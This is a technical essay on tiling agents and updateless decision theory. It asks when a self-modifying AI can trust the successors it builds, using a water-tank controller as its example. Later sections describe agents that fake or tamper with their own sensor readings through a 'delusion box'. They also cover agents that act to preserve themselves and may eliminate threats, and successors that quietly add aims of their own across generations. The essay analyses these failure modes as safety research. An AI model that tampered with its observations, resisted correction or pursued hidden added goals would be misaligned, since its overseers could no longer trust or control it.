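*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that an agent never does worse by choosing among whole policies, because it can always choose the policy of conditioning on everything it observes. An agent that conditions on its observations, however, can't always imitate the best policy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that selecting a policy doesn't have the desired effect if the agent has already conditioned on the observation. For example, an agent that is asked to pay after learning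 that a coin landed heads will still prefer the policy of refusing, since paying now has no upside.

Updatelessness also does not settle how an agent should count its influence on a predictor. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* treats functional decision theory as combining updatelessness with an unusual notion of causality. If two copies of an agent must each decide whether to cooperate, and neither observes anything first, updatelessness makes no difference to what they do.

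Dai produced two versions of UDT. Let E be the expected value under the prior and u the agent's utility. UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time. For each observation o, it picks the action a that maximises

E(u | my response to o is a)

UDT 1.1 chooses all the responses together, by picking the policy π that maximises

E(u | my policy is π)

Both versions pay in counterfactual mugging. They can differ when an agent must coordinate its responses to different observations. Demski and colleagues show this with a choice between a red and a green button. An agent presses one, forgets doing so, is told that this is its second turn, and presses again. It gets $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if red both times, and otherwise nothing.

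Let g be the agent's probability that its other response is green. UDT 1.0 values green at 10g dollars and red at 5(1 − g) dollars, so it presses red if g is less than a third. It can therefore get stuck with $5, because each response is sensible given what it expects the other to be. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and chooses green on both turns, which is worth $10.

### When does an updateless agent want to rewrite itself?

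An agent that updates in the ordinary way would pay to rewrite its response to heads before Omega flips the coin. Researchers hoped that an updateless agent would not want to, but for a long time they had no proof. *Functional Decision Theory* claimed only that its theory was stable "so far as we know". *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*, a LessWrong post, observed that without a tiling theorem nobody knew whether a UDT agent would endorse UDT. In 2025, Demski and colleagues supplied three theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

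In the model, a self-modifying action forces particular responses to particular observations. Each such action has a look-alike, an ordinary action that appears identical from outside. For example, a robot might pretend to rewire itself with a soldering iron. Any policy that involves self-modification has an effective policy, which replaces the modifications with their look-alikes and contains the forced responses from the start. The two policies produce the same outward behaviour.

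All three theorems assume fairness, meaning that an agent's reward depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs no other assumption. If fairness holds, a self-modifying policy has the same value as its effective policy, which involves no self-modification. So no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than every policy without self-modification.

This proof is short because UDT 1.1 chooses every response in one enormous calculation. This leaves the parent no later decision to trust, which defeats the purpose of the Vingean principle that a parent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its exact actions.

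UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but it might prefer to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1 to avoid problems like the red button. The next theorem therefore adds a coordination assumption. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, the agent must judge each individual response in that policy to be at least as good as its actual response. The red button problem violates this assumption because choosing green on both turns is the better policy, but the agent judges choosing green on one turn to be worse.

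Suppose that at some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one. By fairness, its effective policy is worth as much as its actual policy. By coordination, the ordinary action that the effective policy prescribes at that observation must then look at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this argument too, because the agent trusts itself only by assuming that it judges its own decisions to be good.

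Their last theorem requires UDT 1.0 to reason about its own decision procedure. Suppose that at observation o the agent could take a self-modifying action m, which forces a response r to a different observation o₂. The theorem allows each modification to change only one response, and the new response can't itself be a modification. The proof is as follows.

1. By a finer version of fairness, m is worth the same as its look-alike combined with an existing policy of giving response r to o₂.
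2. That combination is worth no more than the best pair, consisting of an ordinary action at o and any response to o₂.
3. Suppose the agent knows only that its response to o₂ will be the one from the best pair, without knowing which response that is. It must still expect its best ordinary action at o to be worth at least as much as the best pair. This assumption is called faith in joint argmax, where "argmax" means the option with the highest value.
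4. By a further coordination assumption, the response from the best pair is the one that UDT 1.0 would choose at o₂ on its own.
5. The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, so supposing that it will make this choice adds nothing. What remains is the value of its best ordinary action at o, and m is worth no more than that.

In counterfactual mugging, an updating agent assigns a value of $45 to hardwiring itself to pay on heads and $0 to leaving itself unchanged. UDT 1.0 assigns $45 to both options because it expects to pay anyway, so it leaves itself unchanged if the hardwiring costs a cent.

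Faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The agent doesn't have to predict its later action, but it must either know that action's exact value or overestimate it. They concede that this requirement almost violates the Vingean principle. The model also assumes every modification will work, whereas Soares's relaxed theorem allowed for failed installations.

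The conclusion is also limited, because "does not strictly prefer" permits ties. Fairness makes ties common, since every self-modifying policy is worth exactly as much as its effective policy. A parent that wants its design to persist should therefore add a rule that breaks ties in favour of leaving the design unchanged. The theorems also don't depend on what the utility function rewards, so an updateless controller whose utility function rewarded floods would also have no strict preference for changing its design.

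### Can these theorems cover a new sensor?

The model has a fixed set of observations, and a modification can change the response to only one of them. Adding a gauge to the tank controller doesn't fit this model. An observation includes everything the agent perceives and remembers at the time, so a gauge with two readings splits every old observation in two. For example, "the tank is half full" becomes "half full at low pressure" and "half full at high pressure". The old set contains neither. Even if it contained all the new observations, choosing new responses for them would break the rule that a modification changes only one response.

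A parent could avoid this problem by including every possible reading from any future sensor in its prior from the start. Installing the gauge is then an ordinary action that makes some of those readings possible. If the other assumptions hold, the last theorem implies that the controller has no incentive to rewire its responses to the gauge. But the prior must then include an estimate of how often the gauge would read low and what a low reading would imply about the pipe.

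That demand is reasonable for a pressure gauge, but it fails for a reading to which the prior assigns probability zero. The response to such a reading matters only in cases the prior rules out, so every response has the same expected value under the prior. UDT then has no preference between closing the valve and flooding the building. An agent that updates is no better off, since it can't condition on an event of probability zero. The parent would need a fallback policy for such readings, and the theorems don't supply one.

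Alternatively, the parent could treat the successor as a separate agent with its own observations. Demski and colleagues' definition of trust allows this, because it depends only on whether one decision-maker would want to modify another. However, their theorems concern a single policy evaluated under a single prior, so they don't cover this case.

A planned follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, may eventually help. In his writing notes for it, Abram Demski (2025) credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, who suggested that communication between updateless agents could improve the theorems. Demski reports that his first informal proof sketch was incorrect and that he discarded several formal drafts.

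### An attempt to drop logical omniscience

An anonymous, undated manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, tries to weaken faith in joint argmax. It cites a September 2025 manuscript of *Communication & Trust*, so it must be later. Nobody appears to have published a check of its proofs, and its claims need more caution than those of Demski and colleagues. It targets logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. An agent that has to calculate those consequences may misjudge the value of its own future choice.

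If the agent underestimates that value by some amount ε, it prefers a modification by at most ε. The earlier proof uses faith in joint argmax only once, and every step after that is an equality, so the error does not grow.

The next step is to show that the error shrinks with experience. *Tiling Without Omniscience* considers an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly and judges its options by their past rewards. It gives two sets of conditions under which the agent's average preference for rewriting itself tends to zero. The first assumes that the payoffs have a convenient structure and that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to another. The second drops these assumptions but requires the agent to try every pair of ordinary responses infinitely often, at a rate that keeps falling.

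Either route would be hard to use in a safety proof. An average can tend to zero despite infinitely many exceptions, provided they become rare enough, and an irreversible rewrite could happen at one of them. The exploration route partly addresses this problem because, by fairness, a modification is worth the same as a pair of ordinary responses, so the agent can learn its value without performing it. But the tank controller would then have to open the valve at high pressure repeatedly, flooding the building each time.

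At least one proof also looks incomplete. *Tiling Without Omniscience* claims that its learning conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The argument for necessity considers an infinite set of rounds on which the agent fails to learn, but it doesn't rule out that these rounds are too sparse to affect the long-run average.

The more serious limit for a successor with a new sensor is that the manuscript's results assume parent and successor share one set of estimates. Such a successor would certainly form its own estimates, which would require a different proof. The manuscript lists this as an open question.

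### Acting from an old prior

Critics of UDT usually object that it ties an agent to the opinions it held when it knew least. *Embedded Agency* calls the theory elegant but notes that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. A parent that builds a new kind of sensor would struggle to do that.

Defenders reply that an updateless agent can learn from its observations. If the response to each reading affects neither the payoffs on other readings nor the probability of any reading, a policy's value is a sum with one term per reading. Each term is the reading's probability multiplied by the value of the response given that reading. The agent can maximise each term separately, which leads to the same choices as ordinary updating. An updateless tank controller with an ordinary gauge would open the valve at low pressure and leave it shut at high pressure, as an updating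 controller would.

Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which Omega's coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely. The agent first sees some practice flips. Suppose that on tails Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after the same practice flips. UDT 1.1 then uses the flips to estimate the chance of heads, and pays only if that chance is at most 10/11. At 10/11, the expected loss from paying $10 on heads equals the expected gain from receiving $100 on tails.

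Now suppose Omega instead pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over every series of practice flips it might have seen. The agent should then pay no matter which flips it saw. Before the practice flips, committing to pay after a series that has probability p adds $50p to the agent's expected winnings and subtracts at most $10p. UDT therefore ignores evidence only when Omega's prediction ignores it too.

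This answers the complaint only when the prior is roughly right about what the evidence means. For example, if the parent's prior treats a low reading as a sign of high pressure, the successor will misread its gauge forever, unless the prior also allows other experience to correct the mistake.

Some researchers have proposed an open-minded form of updatelessness for this reason. When an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, it revises its prior to include it and then reconsiders its commitments. A successor could apply this to a new kind of sensor by working out what its parent would have thought had the parent known that such readings existed. But it is hard to separate the discovery that a reading is possible from the news that it has occurred, because the first strange reading conveys both. An agent that lets the news influence its revised prior has started to update.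 An agent that wants its $10 back can always describe the coin as a new possibility. A parent would have to approve the revision rule without knowing which possibilities the rule will have to handle.

Another objection grants that the prior is accurate. Suppose Omega flips its coin once, then returns every week to ask for another $10 because of that same flip. If the coin landed heads, an updateless agent pays forever for the sake of a tails world that it knows isn't real. If Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, the other world is impossible, and an agent with enough time can prove this. This is a bigger problem for anyone who must live with the successor afterwards than for a parent that decides what to build before it knows the coin or the digit, since that parent values each week's bet at $45.

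Limited computing power makes the prior worse. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so commitments based on them would be nearly arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to treat the results of its own thinking as UDT treats practice flips, using them wherever that is advantageous. Sam Eisenstat's modified form of logical induction lets them define what such an agent observes as it thinks. But the agent must also reason sensibly about the consequences of its own possible responses, and they only conjecture which further conditions would ensure this. Martín Soto and Demski's earlier version of UDT for logical inductors produced no tiling theorem.

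According to a comment on *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*, Newcomb's problem with a visible box comes close to testing what a parent needs here, because it rewards a decision procedure that doesn't use information the agent has. But the problem ends after one choice, so the procedure can't benefit from becoming stronger than the agent that wrote it.

Fairness may also fail outside a thought experiment. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes hypothetical "mind police" who destroy any agent that uses a particular decision theory, whatever the agent does. Such a rule could target any decision theory, and an agent that the police would destroy for being updateless has a strong reason to rewrite itself. A predictor that runs the successor's code to find out what it will do is fair in the required sense, but a rival or regulator that reacts to the type of code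 is not. A parent that relies on the theorems therefore has to show that its successor won't meet such a rival or regulator.

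## What changes when the successor has better actuators or faster reactions?

Unlike a new sensor, a new pump or a faster processor need not give the successor premises that its parent lacked. If the tank controller builds a successor with a pump but no new gauge, both agents can know the same facts, and the successor's proofs can start from T alone. The parent's four-step argument then works unchanged, even if the parent can't run the pump itself, because the first step already covers every action a open to the successor.

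The argument does need T to describe the pump correctly, and the parent has never used one.

### Actions the parent could never take

Suppose the pump moves 100 litres a minute. According to T, running it for ten minutes fills the 1,000-litre tank, and water leaves the pump only through the pipe to the tank. The successor can therefore prove that running the pump for ten minutes achieves G, a full tank and a dry building. But at full speed, the real pump also sprays water onto the floor through a relief outlet. The theorem holds wherever T's axioms are true, but one of them is false for this building. The building therefore floods even though the verifier checked the proof correctly and the parent inspected the verifier correctly.

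If T had not specified where the water goes, there would be no proof that the building stays dry, and the pump would stay off. The word "only" makes the faulty proof possible. A statement of what an action leaves unchanged is called a frame axiom, and a theory of action can hardly do without them, since proving that the building stays dry requires ruling out other effects of the pump. But if the designers forgot a side effect, the frame axiom that rules it out is false, and the verifier will accept it anyway. If a sound moisture sensor later reports the spray, the report contradicts T, and the successor can then prove that any action leads to G, because anything follows from a contradiction.

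A new actuator can also make old axioms false. T includes an axiom that fully opening the inlet valve at low mains pressure fills the tank safely. That was true when the valve was the only device on the pipe. With the pump running upstream, the same action may burst a joint even though the mains pressure is low. The number of possible combinations of actuator settings grows as fast as the number of combinations of sensor readings, so it is impractical for the parent to patch T one combination at a time. General laws work better, such as "this joint bursts above six bar, whatever raised the pressure", because they stay true when someone adds a pump.

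### When doing nothing does harm

Much of the guarantee in this design depends on the null outcome ∅. A verifier can only withhold permission, so the parent must prove that an idle successor is harmless. That is easy to show for a tank on an ordinary night. But idling is not harmless when the situation gets worse while the successor looks for a proof, which is when a parent would most want a fast successor.

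Suppose a pipe starts to leak half a litre a second into a 20-litre tray, which overflows after 40 seconds. The valve takes five seconds to close, and the leak continues at the full rate until it has closed. The parent needs a minute to prove that closing the valve is acceptable.

| Controller | Time to find the proof | Valve closed after | Water on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 60 s | 65 s | 12.5 litres |
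| Successor, 1.5 times as fast | 40 s | 45 s | 2.5 litres |
| Successor, twice as fast | 30 s | 35 s | None |
| Successor with a stored proof | About 0 s | 5 s | None |

A successor twice as fast prevents the flood, but the parent can't approve it by the old argument, because step 2 required that a successor that takes no action leads to ∅, and here inaction leads to a flood. The parent would instead have to prove that the successor will find its proof within 35 seconds. The parent hasn't seen the result of that search, and search times vary enormously from one proof to another. If the parent foresees a leak, it can find the proof beforehand and store it in the successor, but the successor then reacts quickly only to hazards that the parent has already thought through.

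Thinking faster helps only up to a point. If the pipe leaks five litres a second, the tray overflows after four seconds, before the valve can close, so only a better actuator would help.

Fallenstein and Soares use a fallback policy instead of ∅ as the basis for comparison, which copes better with emergencies. The parent's own fallback already lets the building flood, so an idle successor is no worse and the parent may build it. But the guarantee then provides very little protection. It is more useful to give the successor a reflex as its fallback, so that it closes the valve when the moisture sensor trips and searches for proofs afterwards. The parent has to prove only once that the reflex is at least as good as its own fallback. This works when one response is safe in nearly every emergency, but if the same pipe feeds the sprinklers, closing the valve during a fire could be the worst thing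 to do.

Stopping halfway also differs from never acting. If a successor opens the valve and then finds no proof that it may close the valve, it has still acted, so ∅ doesn't describe the result. Its proof for opening the valve must therefore cover the case where it finds no further proof. That case is much easier to cover if a spring closes the valve unless the controller holds it open.

### Environments that do not wait

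The usual models leave out these problems because they assume the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. Fallenstein and Soares's model omits thinking time, so a successor that takes a year to choose is worth as much as one that takes a millisecond. They started from Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), in which the agent is part of its environment and subject to the environment's limits on time and space, but they dropped the timing to simplify the model.

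Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers account for timing in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*. In the standard framework, agent and environment are programs that take turns, and an agent can't tell whether its latest observation took a second or a billion years to arrive. Their agent and environment are Moore machines, devices with finitely many internal states that read one symbol and output one symbol in every cycle. Both run at once, so while an agent spends many cycles on a calculation, its last output, or whatever provisional output it produces, keeps acting on the environment.

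When the environment keeps applying the last output until a new one arrives, a controller that has just opened a valve keeps it open while it computes whether to close it. An idle successor there is still carrying out its last action, so the parent must prove either that every output the successor might get stuck on is harmless, or that the successor always switches to a safe provisional output before it starts a long calculation.

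Zimmermann and colleagues use the cycles to separate two kinds of progress. An agent adapts when it learns from past observations to choose a better action in the same situation, and it improves itself when it finds the same action sooner. In their framework, a rewrite that halves the time needed to close the valve can determine whether the tray overflows, but the same rewrite has no value in a framework where the environment stays the same until the agent acts.

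They judge an agent by its worst loss across a family of environments, without using a proof. An agent's loss in an environment is the gap between its score and the best score that any agent in a given family achieves there. A Gödel agent is one whose worst loss is as small as possible. In a preliminary simulation with 500 random environments, they drew 100,000 random agents for each number of internal states. Agents with more states had smaller losses, though each added state helped less. The simulation varied the number of states and did not isolate the effect of speed. A parent that chose its successor this way would also learn nothing about environments outside the family.

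Zimmermann and colleagues also give an example in which passivity looks safe for two decades. A simulated insurance company starts with capital of 1, collects a premium of 0.01 a month and has a 10% chance each month of paying a claim. If it keeps its capital in cash, it does better at first than if it holds German shares, but it goes bankrupt in month 273. With shares and the same premiums and claims, it survives all 302 months. This is a single run over one stretch of share prices, so it is weak evidence in favour of shares. But the average claim is 0.2, so claims cost about 0.02 a month, twice the premium, and the cash was bound to run out. A parent could have correctly proved that inaction was harmless for 20 years and still have built a company that failed less than three years later.

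### Safety for κ steps

A proof that covers 20 years is not enough if the successor runs for 23, but full trust in an endless line of successors runs into the Löbian obstacle. Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which uses an unspecified whole number κ, is a compromise between the two. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft applies it to agents by replacing "safe" with "safe for κ steps".

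Let Safe(t, n) mean that nothing unacceptable happens in the n clock ticks after tick t. An agent may take action a at tick t only if its theory proves ā → Safe(t, κ). Suppose that at tick 0 a parent considers building a successor with the same theory and criterion. The parent must prove that doing so leads to Safe(0, κ). In simplified notation, the argument is as follows.

1. If κ = 0, there are no ticks to cover and nothing to prove. So suppose κ > 0.
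2. Building a successor takes at least one tick, so the successor's first action a comes at some tick t ≥ 1. The parent knows from the design that the theory proves ā → Safe(t, κ).
3. By the axioms for κ, what the theory proves is true with κ − 1 in place of κ, so Safe(t, κ − 1) is true. Nothing unacceptable happens between tick t and tick t + κ − 1.
4. Since t is at least 1, t + κ − 1 is at least κ. The successor's proof therefore covers the time from its first action up to tick κ.
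5. The parent proves separately that the building work is harmless and that an idle successor is harmless, which covers the time before the first action and the case in which no action comes.

An agent loses one step by trusting its successor, but the time taken to build the successor makes up for it. The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument, so the sequence can continue indefinitely. For an arithmetical theory, the axioms hold whatever whole number κ stands for, so someone outside the system can conclude that the action is safe for n ticks for every n, and therefore permanently. The agents themselves can prove only that things stay safe for κ ticks, and their criterion doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

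The goal must also be one that fails at a definite time if it fails at all, such as "the tank is full by tick 20,000" rather than "someone eventually closes the valve". After a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Yudkowsky wrote up a related result by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which he called the Procrastination Theorem. If each theory in an infinite series proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models, which contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, someone might close the valve at a tick with a nonstandard number, which would mean that no one ever closes it in the real building.

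In the framework of Zimmermann and colleagues, a faster successor can't violate the assumption that building takes at least one tick, because each machine's output reaches the other only in the next cycle. A faster agent may need fewer cycles to reach a decision, but it always needs at least one. Outside such a framework, whether the assumption holds depends on the length of a tick. If a tick lasts a second and the successor can build its own successor in half a second, step 4 falls half a tick short. A parent that knows this can't complete the proof and won't approve the design. A parent whose axioms wrongly state that building always takes a second will complete the proof, but it will be worthless, like the proof about the pump.

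The parent can shorten the tick to a millisecond. Forty steps then cover 40 milliseconds instead of 40 seconds, but the result holds for every n, so it still covers the 40,000 steps needed to reach the moment when the tray overflows. Greater speed therefore only changes how much real time κ steps cover, as long as some fixed tick is short enough for every later generation. The parent needs a physical reason to believe that such a tick exists. If each generation took half as long to build as the one before, starting at one second, infinitely many generations would fit into two seconds and no fixed tick would be short enough.

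An early version of Fallenstein's device counted rewrites instead of ticks. A faster successor can't invalidate that count, but in the halving case the guarantee would never extend past two seconds, however many rewrites it covered.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a toy model in which the choice of unit also matters. A program X is offered either chocolate or the source code of another program Y as its successor. X loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a successor that refuses it, and so on. X wins if it never loses. Suppose X always accepts chocolate, and accepts Y whenever standard arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, so is Y". If X accepts Y, that statement is true, because a winner accepts only winners. Standard arithmetic can prove that X accepting Y implies the statement, so by Löb's theorem it proves the statement itself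 for every Y, and X accepts every program, including those that lose.

The repaired X accepts Y only if arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X can accept itself, since nothing loses in fewer steps than itself. X is also safe if arithmetic is sound. It can't lose in one step, so neither can any Y that it accepts, which means X can't lose in two steps, and so on. Löb's theorem no longer applies, because accepting Y now shows only that Y is safe for one step fewer than X. This is the same lost step as in the κ argument, although the post leaves open whether the two methods are related.

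A reader objected that Y could run X to completion and then refuse the chocolate, so Y would certainly lose, but later than X. The reply was that a step means one successor, however long that successor computes. Under the reader's interpretation, a harmful program could be approved because it was slow.

### Aims that the proof does not exclude

A correct description of the pump and a valid proof about timing do not determine what else the successor does. Suppose its goal is G plus an added aim H, to run as much water as possible through the meter. Every action that provably leads to both G and H provably leads to G, so a parent that cares only about G can approve this successor. The successor will approve only agents that pursue both, and one of those may have a further aim. Added aims can therefore build up over generations, and nothing under this criterion removes them. The 2013 draft compares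 them to barnacles, which collect on a ship's hull.

A more capable successor can do more to pursue the added aims. Suppose the controller has six hours to fill the 1,000-litre tank through a valve that passes 10 litres a minute. It can draw 3,600 litres, fill the tank, and run the other 2,600 through the meter and down the drain. With the pump, it can draw 36,000 litres and waste 35,000. Both successors fill the tank and keep the building dry, but the tank holds no more than before, so all the extra water the pump draws is available for H.

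According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the draft, the draft's agents were meant to form a repeating pattern that included giving their offspring similar goals. The criterion of action permits that pattern but doesn't enforce it. Forbidding a successor from approving anything its parent would refuse isn't enough either. Wei Dai suggested a rule like this for the chocolate game, under which X accepts Y only if Y provably says yes to chocolate and accepts no successor that X would reject. If Y has an extra goal, it is more selective, so it still passes.

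The parent could require the successor's stated goal to match G word for word. That would keep H out of the verifier, but the suggester would still choose among all the actions that lead to G, and it could consistently favour the ones that waste water. The designers could add a limit to G, such as 1,100 litres a night, but they would have to anticipate the problem before installing the pump.

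## What if the sensor is wrong, or reports something the parent cannot express?

The repairs described so far assume that the parent knows what the new sensor's readings mean. The central trust lemma, in which the parent proves that all the successor's beliefs are true, requires every sensor to be sound. Good's theorem requires the parent to know how often the sensor errs. But real gauges stick, drift and corrode, and a parent that has never used a sensor is unlikely to know every way it can fail.

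### One false reading

Suppose the pressure gauge is stuck at "low". The pressure tonight is high, so fully opening the valve will burst a joint. The tank controller's successor reasons as follows.

1. The pressure is low. (The gauge added this belief.)
2. If the pressure is low and the successor opens the valve, the outcome is G or ∅. (This is a theorem of T.)
3. So if the successor opens the valve, the outcome is G or ∅.

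Line 3 meets the criterion of action, so the verifier passes the proposal and the building floods. Line 2 is true and the step to line 3 is valid, so the only fault is the belief in line 1.

The other repair, which puts the reading into the theorem, fails in the same way. Its proof relies on T's axiom that the gauge reads low only when the pressure is low, and the stuck needle makes that axiom false.

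Because logical proof is monotonic, no later reading can remove the false belief. A second gauge can make things worse. If it works and reads high, its reading contradicts the first, and the successor can then prove that any action leads to G.

The parent can prevent this by assuming less. Suppose T states only that at most one of the two gauges is wrong. Two low readings then prove that the pressure is low. If the gauges disagree, the successor cannot tell which is right, so the valve stays shut. With three gauges and at most one wrong, the majority reading must be correct, so the successor can act even when one needle sticks. This requires extra hardware, and the weaker assumption can still be false, since three gauges of the same make on the same pipe may all freeze on the same night.

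### A sensor that is less accurate than the parent thinks

Errors are less catastrophic when the successor reasons with probabilities, but they can still break the guarantee. In the coin bet, heads pays $50, tails pays $10 and declining pays $20. Suppose parent and successor both believe that a free camera shows the correct side 90% of the time, so the successor bets when the camera shows heads and declines when it shows tails. If the camera's true accuracy is a, the successor averages 15 + 20a dollars. The same formula applied when the sensor was accurate and the successor understood it, but now it holds however low a is, because the mistaken belief keeps the successor using the camera in the same way.

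| True accuracy | Successor's average | Average if the successor knew the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $33 | $33 |
| 75% | $30 | $30 |
| 50% | $25 | $30 |
| 25% | $20 | $30 |
| 10% | $17 | $33 |

At 50% accuracy the successor would do better to ignore the camera and always bet, which is worth $30. At 10% it gets less than the $20 fallback that the parent's proof promised. The guarantee fails once the true accuracy drops below 25%. The last column shows that the wrong belief about the camera causes the loss. (At 10% accuracy, a successor that knew would read the camera backwards.)

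A camera that shows heads or tails at random is still right half the time, so only a systematic fault, such as reversed wiring, could bring its accuracy below 25%. But that margin is specific to this bet. If declining paid $35, the guarantee would fail below 62.5% accuracy. A successor with a random camera would then earn $32.50 on average, less than it would get by always declining.

The two kinds of error may also differ in frequency. Suppose the camera shows heads with probability h when the coin lands heads, and with probability t when it lands tails. The successor then averages 20 + 15h − 5t dollars. The same formula applies to an untrusted suggester that can secretly see the coin, so a rival who controlled the camera could also reduce the average to $15.

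A successor can learn a camera's accuracy from experience if its prior allows for a fault. Suppose the prior gives a 99% chance that the camera is 90% accurate and a 1% chance that reversed wiring makes it 10% accurate. After each reading, the successor finds out how the coin landed. Each wrong reading multiplies the odds of reversed wiring by nine, so three in a row raise its probability from 1% to about 88%, and the successor starts to treat each reading as evidence for the opposite result.

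This kind of learning depends on realizability, the assumption that the prior gives some probability to the process that generates the observations. *Embedded Agency* lists several things that can go wrong without it, including that an agent's probabilities can oscillate forever. For example, suppose a broken camera is right only half the time, but the prior allows only for accuracies of 90% and 10%. Each right reading multiplies the odds that the camera is reliable by nine, and each wrong reading divides them by nine. The odds therefore wander at random, and the successor alternates forever between near certainty that the camera is reliable and near certainty that it is reversed, averaging $25 in both states.

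The parent could have prevented this by giving some probability to an accuracy of 50%, but it can't list every possible fault. *Embedded Agency* argues more generally that an agent smaller than its environment can't store even one exact hypothesis about that environment.

### When the successor can influence its own sensor

The successor might also cause a false reading itself if its actuators can reach the gauge. T might still contain the unqualified statement that the gauge reads low only when the pressure is low.

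1. If the successor bends the needle to "low", the gauge reads low.
2. The gauge reads low only when the pressure is low.
3. So if the successor bends the needle to "low", the pressure is low.

The successor can therefore prove that it is safe to bend the needle and then open the valve. The error arises because its theory assumes that the gauge always shows the true state of the pipe, which holds only if the gauge is untouched. The successor has no motive to deceive itself.

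Some agents have a motive to falsify their own observations. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), model this with a "delusion box", a device between the environment and the agent's inputs. If the environment produces observation oᵉ, the agent receives d(oᵉ), where d is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first d leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with a program that outputs anything, such as an image of a full tank.

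Ring and Orseau consider four agents and argue that three of them would use the box:

- A reinforcement learner, which maximises a reward signal that it receives as an input, sets the signal to its maximum.
- A goal-seeker, whose goal is a condition on its observations, produces observations that meet the condition.
- A prediction-seeker, which gets utility for predicting its next input, makes its inputs predictable.
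- A knowledge-seeker, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the environment as it can, has no lasting use for the box because the box hides the environment.

In Ring and Orseau's model, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal, so even a small chance that the box exists can lead the goal-seeker to use it. If filling the tank takes six steps and the box could show a full tank in one, the agent uses the box once it puts that chance above 1 in 32. Requiring the agent to prove that a change raises its utility doesn't help, and Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would not prevent this. If the utility function refers only to inputs, it is a theorem that controlling the inputs gives higher utility.

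A deluded agent may not be idle. In a second version of the model, the environment can rewrite the agent's code, which gives the agent a reason to protect it. Ring and Orseau argue that under reasonable conditions the reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. A goal-seeker might make itself safe before using the delusion box, perhaps by hiding or eliminating threats. A parent therefore can't treat a deluded successor as the null outcome ∅.

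To exclude all this, the parent has to prove two things. The first is that the successor's goal concerns the water and not the readings. *Embedded Agency* explains why this matters with a box that issues rewards. An agent that seeks a high output from the box has a reason to tamper with it. If the agent instead uses the box to evaluate the predicted outcomes of its plans, a plan to tamper gets a low score, because the box scores the plan before any tampering. Similarly, a controller that evaluates plans by G gains nothing from a false image of a full tank.

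The parent must also prove that the sensor stays sound whatever the successor does. In Ring and Orseau's terms, d must leave every observation unchanged for every action the successor can take. This is plausible if the gauge is sealed and the successor can only turn valves. Each new actuator makes the proof harder, and the successor may build machines with actuators of their own. The parent could weaken the axiom to "the gauge reads low only if the pressure is low or something has touched the needle". The successor would then have to prove that nothing has touched the needle, which would probably require another sensor.

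An agent with a goal about the world also needs a good model of it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and is shot while trying to dry their hair. A successor with new sensors will need to improve its model, and doing so can leave its goal without a clear meaning.

### Readings outside the parent's language

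The central trust lemma covers every sentence φ about the environment that the parent's language can express, but no others. Suppose that in T, water can be in the pipe, in the tank or on the floor. The successor has a hygrometer, which measures humidity, and comes to believe the air contains water vapour. T has no word for vapour, so this belief is neither true nor false under the parent's definition of truth. To extend the lemma, the parent needs a mapping from the successor's statements to its own.

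The parent could verify safety without a full mapping. The verifier passes an action only if the successor believes that the action leads to G or ∅. That belief uses only old words, so it is true as long as some interpretation of the new words makes all the successor's beliefs true. "The hygrometer shows 80" is harmless because the parent can interpret it as a fact about a display, but it is useless until the successor adds laws that connect humidity with water on the floor. The parent would have to prove that those laws have a true interpretation without knowing what they are about.

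The goal G is a separate problem because it requires the building to be "dry", which is ambiguous. If "dry" means no water on the floor, humid air doesn't matter. If it means no water outside the pipe and the tank, the building has never been dry. The two meanings coincide in T, so the designers had no reason to choose between them.

Peter de Blanc calls such a case an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of the environment, including the states and objects in it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has a way to evaluate a state.

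A parent could define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the agent's model changes. De Blanc rejects this because readings are only a proxy for what the designers care about, and the agent may manipulate them. Such a goal therefore gives the successor a reason to tamper with its sensors. If the parent instead defines the goal in terms of the world, the goal may become ambiguous when the sensors reveal something new.

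*Embedded Agency* suggests a partial solution. It argues that everything people value exists only in high-level models, which describe things like tables and chairs, so people can keep their values when their understanding of the underlying physics changes. A goal of "no puddles" would similarly survive the discovery that water is made of molecules. But models at different levels don't match perfectly, and a contradiction between them might be a harmless approximation or a serious error. *Embedded Agency* also leaves open what happens to values when the high-level model itself changes radically.

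### Translating a goal between models

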